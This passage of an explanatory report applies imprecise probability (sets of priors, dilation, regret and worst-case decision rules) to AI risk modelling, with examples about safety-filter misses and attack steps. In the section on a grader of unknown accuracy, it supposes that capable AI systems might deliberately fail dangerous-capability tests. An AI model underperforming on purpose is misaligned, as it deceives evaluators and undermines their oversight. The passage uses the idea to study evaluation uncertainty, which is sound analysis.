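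The range for s comes from two questions about imagined data. The first is how many single failures in a row it would take for the analyst to halve the highest estimate for multiple failures. The answer, ten, becomes the upper value of s. The second is how many multiple failures in a row it would take for the analyst to halve the lowest estimate for single failures. The answer, one, becomes the lower value. The model therefore reacts quickly to multiple failures and slowly to single ones. A developer could ask experts similar questions about clean tests and misses.

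The last column still leaves out the uniform prior's 2.5%, because the set keeps the experts' means. The set's bounds cover only the priors the analyst chose to include. Troffaes and colleagues rejected s = 2 partly because of its results on these 36 events, so the data influenced the choice of prior.

Event rates need a different starting set, because a rate has no natural upper limit. If the set includes every prior mean from zero to infinity, the upper bound on the expected rate stays infinite however long the record is. Troffaes and colleagues therefore start from a bounded range. In their example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, two power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power when both lines fail. National statistics put each line's failure rate between 0.175 and 0.525 a year, and the share of failures that involve both lines between 10% and 20%. In 12 years there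 were 11 failures, three of which involved both lines. The expected rate of double failures under the model is 0.19 to 0.24 a year, compared with 0.25 from the data alone.

For the failure rate of a single line, the prior's strength was fixed at three years of observation. The observed rate was 0.58, above the whole prior range, but the posterior range was only 0.54 to 0.58. Letting the strength vary from one to ten years would have widened the posterior range to between 0.46 and 0.58.

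### Dilation

Updating a set of priors can also widen its range of probabilities, whatever the data turn out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated second event has an unknown chance p, anywhere from 0 to 1. An observer sees neither, but learns whether they agree. They agree if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event does not happen. For any value of p,

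P(agree) = ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½
P(heads | agree) = ½p/½ = p
P(heads | disagree) = 1 − p

Learning whether the coin and the event agree widens the probability of heads from exactly ½ to the full range from 0 to 1, whichever answer turns out to be true.

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this shows a defect in imprecise probability. The observer knows nothing about the second event, so learning that it agrees with the coin seems irrelevant to how the coin landed. White also appealed to the Reflection Principle, under which people should already believe what they expect to believe later. The observer knows that the range will soon be 0 to 1, so by this principle it should be 0 to 1 now, even for a fair coin.

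James Joyce, another philosopher, defended imprecise probability by arguing that the news is relevant for every value of p except ½. If p is 90%, for example, the chance of heads is 90% after agreement and 10% after disagreement. The two messages therefore leave the observer with different beliefs, even though the overall range of probabilities is the same after either one. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, objects that Joyce's account can still lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. Defenders of Joyce's account must therefore either find a good reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

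Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, think the best-known examples of dilation rest on a confusion about independence. If the coin and the news were independent under every prior in the set, the chance of heads would stay at ½. But the news is whether the coin and a second event agree, and the coin is generally not independent of that, even though it is independent of the second event. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, later showed that Pedersen and Wheeler's general conditions for dilation were wrong. The argument about the coin still holds, because it follows directly from the definition of independence.

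Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider preventing dilation by changing the update rule or by allowing only sets that cannot dilate. Gong and Meng show in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) that the same set can dilate under one rule and not under another. But they find the opposite effect, in which the range narrows whatever the observer learns, just as unsettling. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, find similar losses of opinion in a much broader class of theories, not only those that use sets of probabilities.

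The replies by Joyce and by Pedersen and Wheeler largely answer the charge that the news is irrelevant, but a practical problem remains. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

### A test of unknown accuracy

In a risk model, dilation could arise from a test of unknown accuracy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system can complete an attack step, and an automated grader reports whether it can. If the grader is equally accurate whether or not the system can complete the step, the updated chance equals the grader's accuracy after a report of "able" and one minus that accuracy after a report of "unable".

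| Grader's accuracy | Chance after "able" | Chance after "unable" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 60% to 90% | 10% to 40% |
| 40% to 90% | 40% to 90% | 10% to 60% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Dilation occurs if the grader might be wrong more often than right, because the analyst then doesn't know whether the grader's report should raise or lower their probabilities. This could happen in AI evaluations if capable systems deliberately fail tests of dangerous capabilities, since a low score could then be a sign of ability. A rise in a company's incident reports can be just as ambiguous.

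Suppose that releasing the system would gain $3 million if it cannot complete the step and lose $2 million if it can. At a 50% chance, the expected gain is $0.5 million. After either report from a grader of completely unknown accuracy, the worst-case expectation is a loss of $2 million. A developer who decides by the worst case would therefore release the system without reading the report, but would hold the system back after reading it, whatever the result. By that rule, the developer should pay up to $0.5 million to avoid seeing a free report. It would be better to spend the money testing the grader on systems whose abilities are already known.

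### Averaging the priors

Averaging the experts' priors gives a single answer that puts more weight on the priors that predicted the data best. The earlier mixture, with equal starting weights on the filter expert's prior and a uniform one, gave 15.7% after three misses in 20. A set containing both priors gives a range from 3.2% to 18%, without weighting them by how well they predicted the result.

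A prior that predicted the data very badly can therefore still determine one end of the range. One proposed remedy is to drop priors that gave the data an extremely low probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the idea as unfinished.

An average hides disagreement between experts, and its value can depend on when the analyst takes it. Suppose one expert gives each of five attack steps a chance of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the steps independent. Their estimates for the whole attack are 0.4% and 13%. Averaging these gives 6.8%, while averaging each step first and then multiplying gives only 3.1%. SaferAI's simulation uses one expert per run, so it corresponds to the 6.8%. That average no longer treats the steps as independent, even though both experts did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this side effect of averaging.

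When experts give different priors, the analyst should run the whole model once for each expert and take the lowest and highest results. Taking the lowest and highest value at each step instead can make the range too wide. Suppose one expert gives two independent steps of an attack chances of 10% and 50%, and another gives them 50% and 10%. Both experts put the whole attack at 5%, but combining the lowest and highest values at each step gives a range from 1% to 25%.

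If nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, even precise estimates for single steps give only a range for the whole attack's chance of success. The earlier attack with five 60% steps has an 8% chance of success if the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

### Decisions from bounds

Bounds are enough to make a decision when every prior in the set leads to the same choice. Under Walley's model with s = 2, two misses in 20 trials justify withdrawing the filter at the developer's 5% limit, because the lower bound is 9.1%. With one miss or none, the range includes 5%, so the bounds do not determine the choice. The developer could keep testing, and a total of 39 trials with no misses would bring the upper bound below 5%.

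If the decision cannot wait, the developer needs another rule. This example uses the range of 2.3% to 9.5% that followed three misses in the table of widening sets. It assumes that each percentage point of missed requests costs $1 million, that human review costs $2 million and halves the misses, and that withdrawing the filter costs $5 million. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost.

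| Option | Expected cost ($ million) | Largest regret ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 2.3 to 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Add human review | 3.1 to 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Withdraw the filter | 5 | 2.7 |

A developer who minimises the worst-case cost would withdraw the filter, and one who minimises the largest regret would add human review. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Here it permits all three, because keeping the filter is best below 4%, review is best from 4% to 6%, and withdrawal is best above 6%. The choice between these rules depends on how much the developer wants to guard against the worst case, and more data analysis cannot determine that.

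A developer who compares only the ranges can overlook a clear improvement. Suppose a software patch costs $0.5 million and prevents 30% of the misses. The expected cost with the patch runs from $2.1 million to $7.2 million, which overlaps the range for the unpatched filter. But the expected cost is lower with the patch at every miss rate in the set, so the developer should prefer the patch to leaving the filter unchanged.

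Judging options one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose attackers will use one of two routes, but the probability of each is unknown. Each route has a safeguard that costs $10 million and saves $25 million if attackers use that route. The expected result of buying one safeguard ranges from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $15 million. A developer who judges each safeguard by its worst case buys neither, although buying both guarantees a gain of $5 million. The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing combinations of safeguards. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga used two bets with these payoffs to argue against imprecise probabilities. He claimed that no decision rule for them could require accepting at least one of the bets. Critics found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum.
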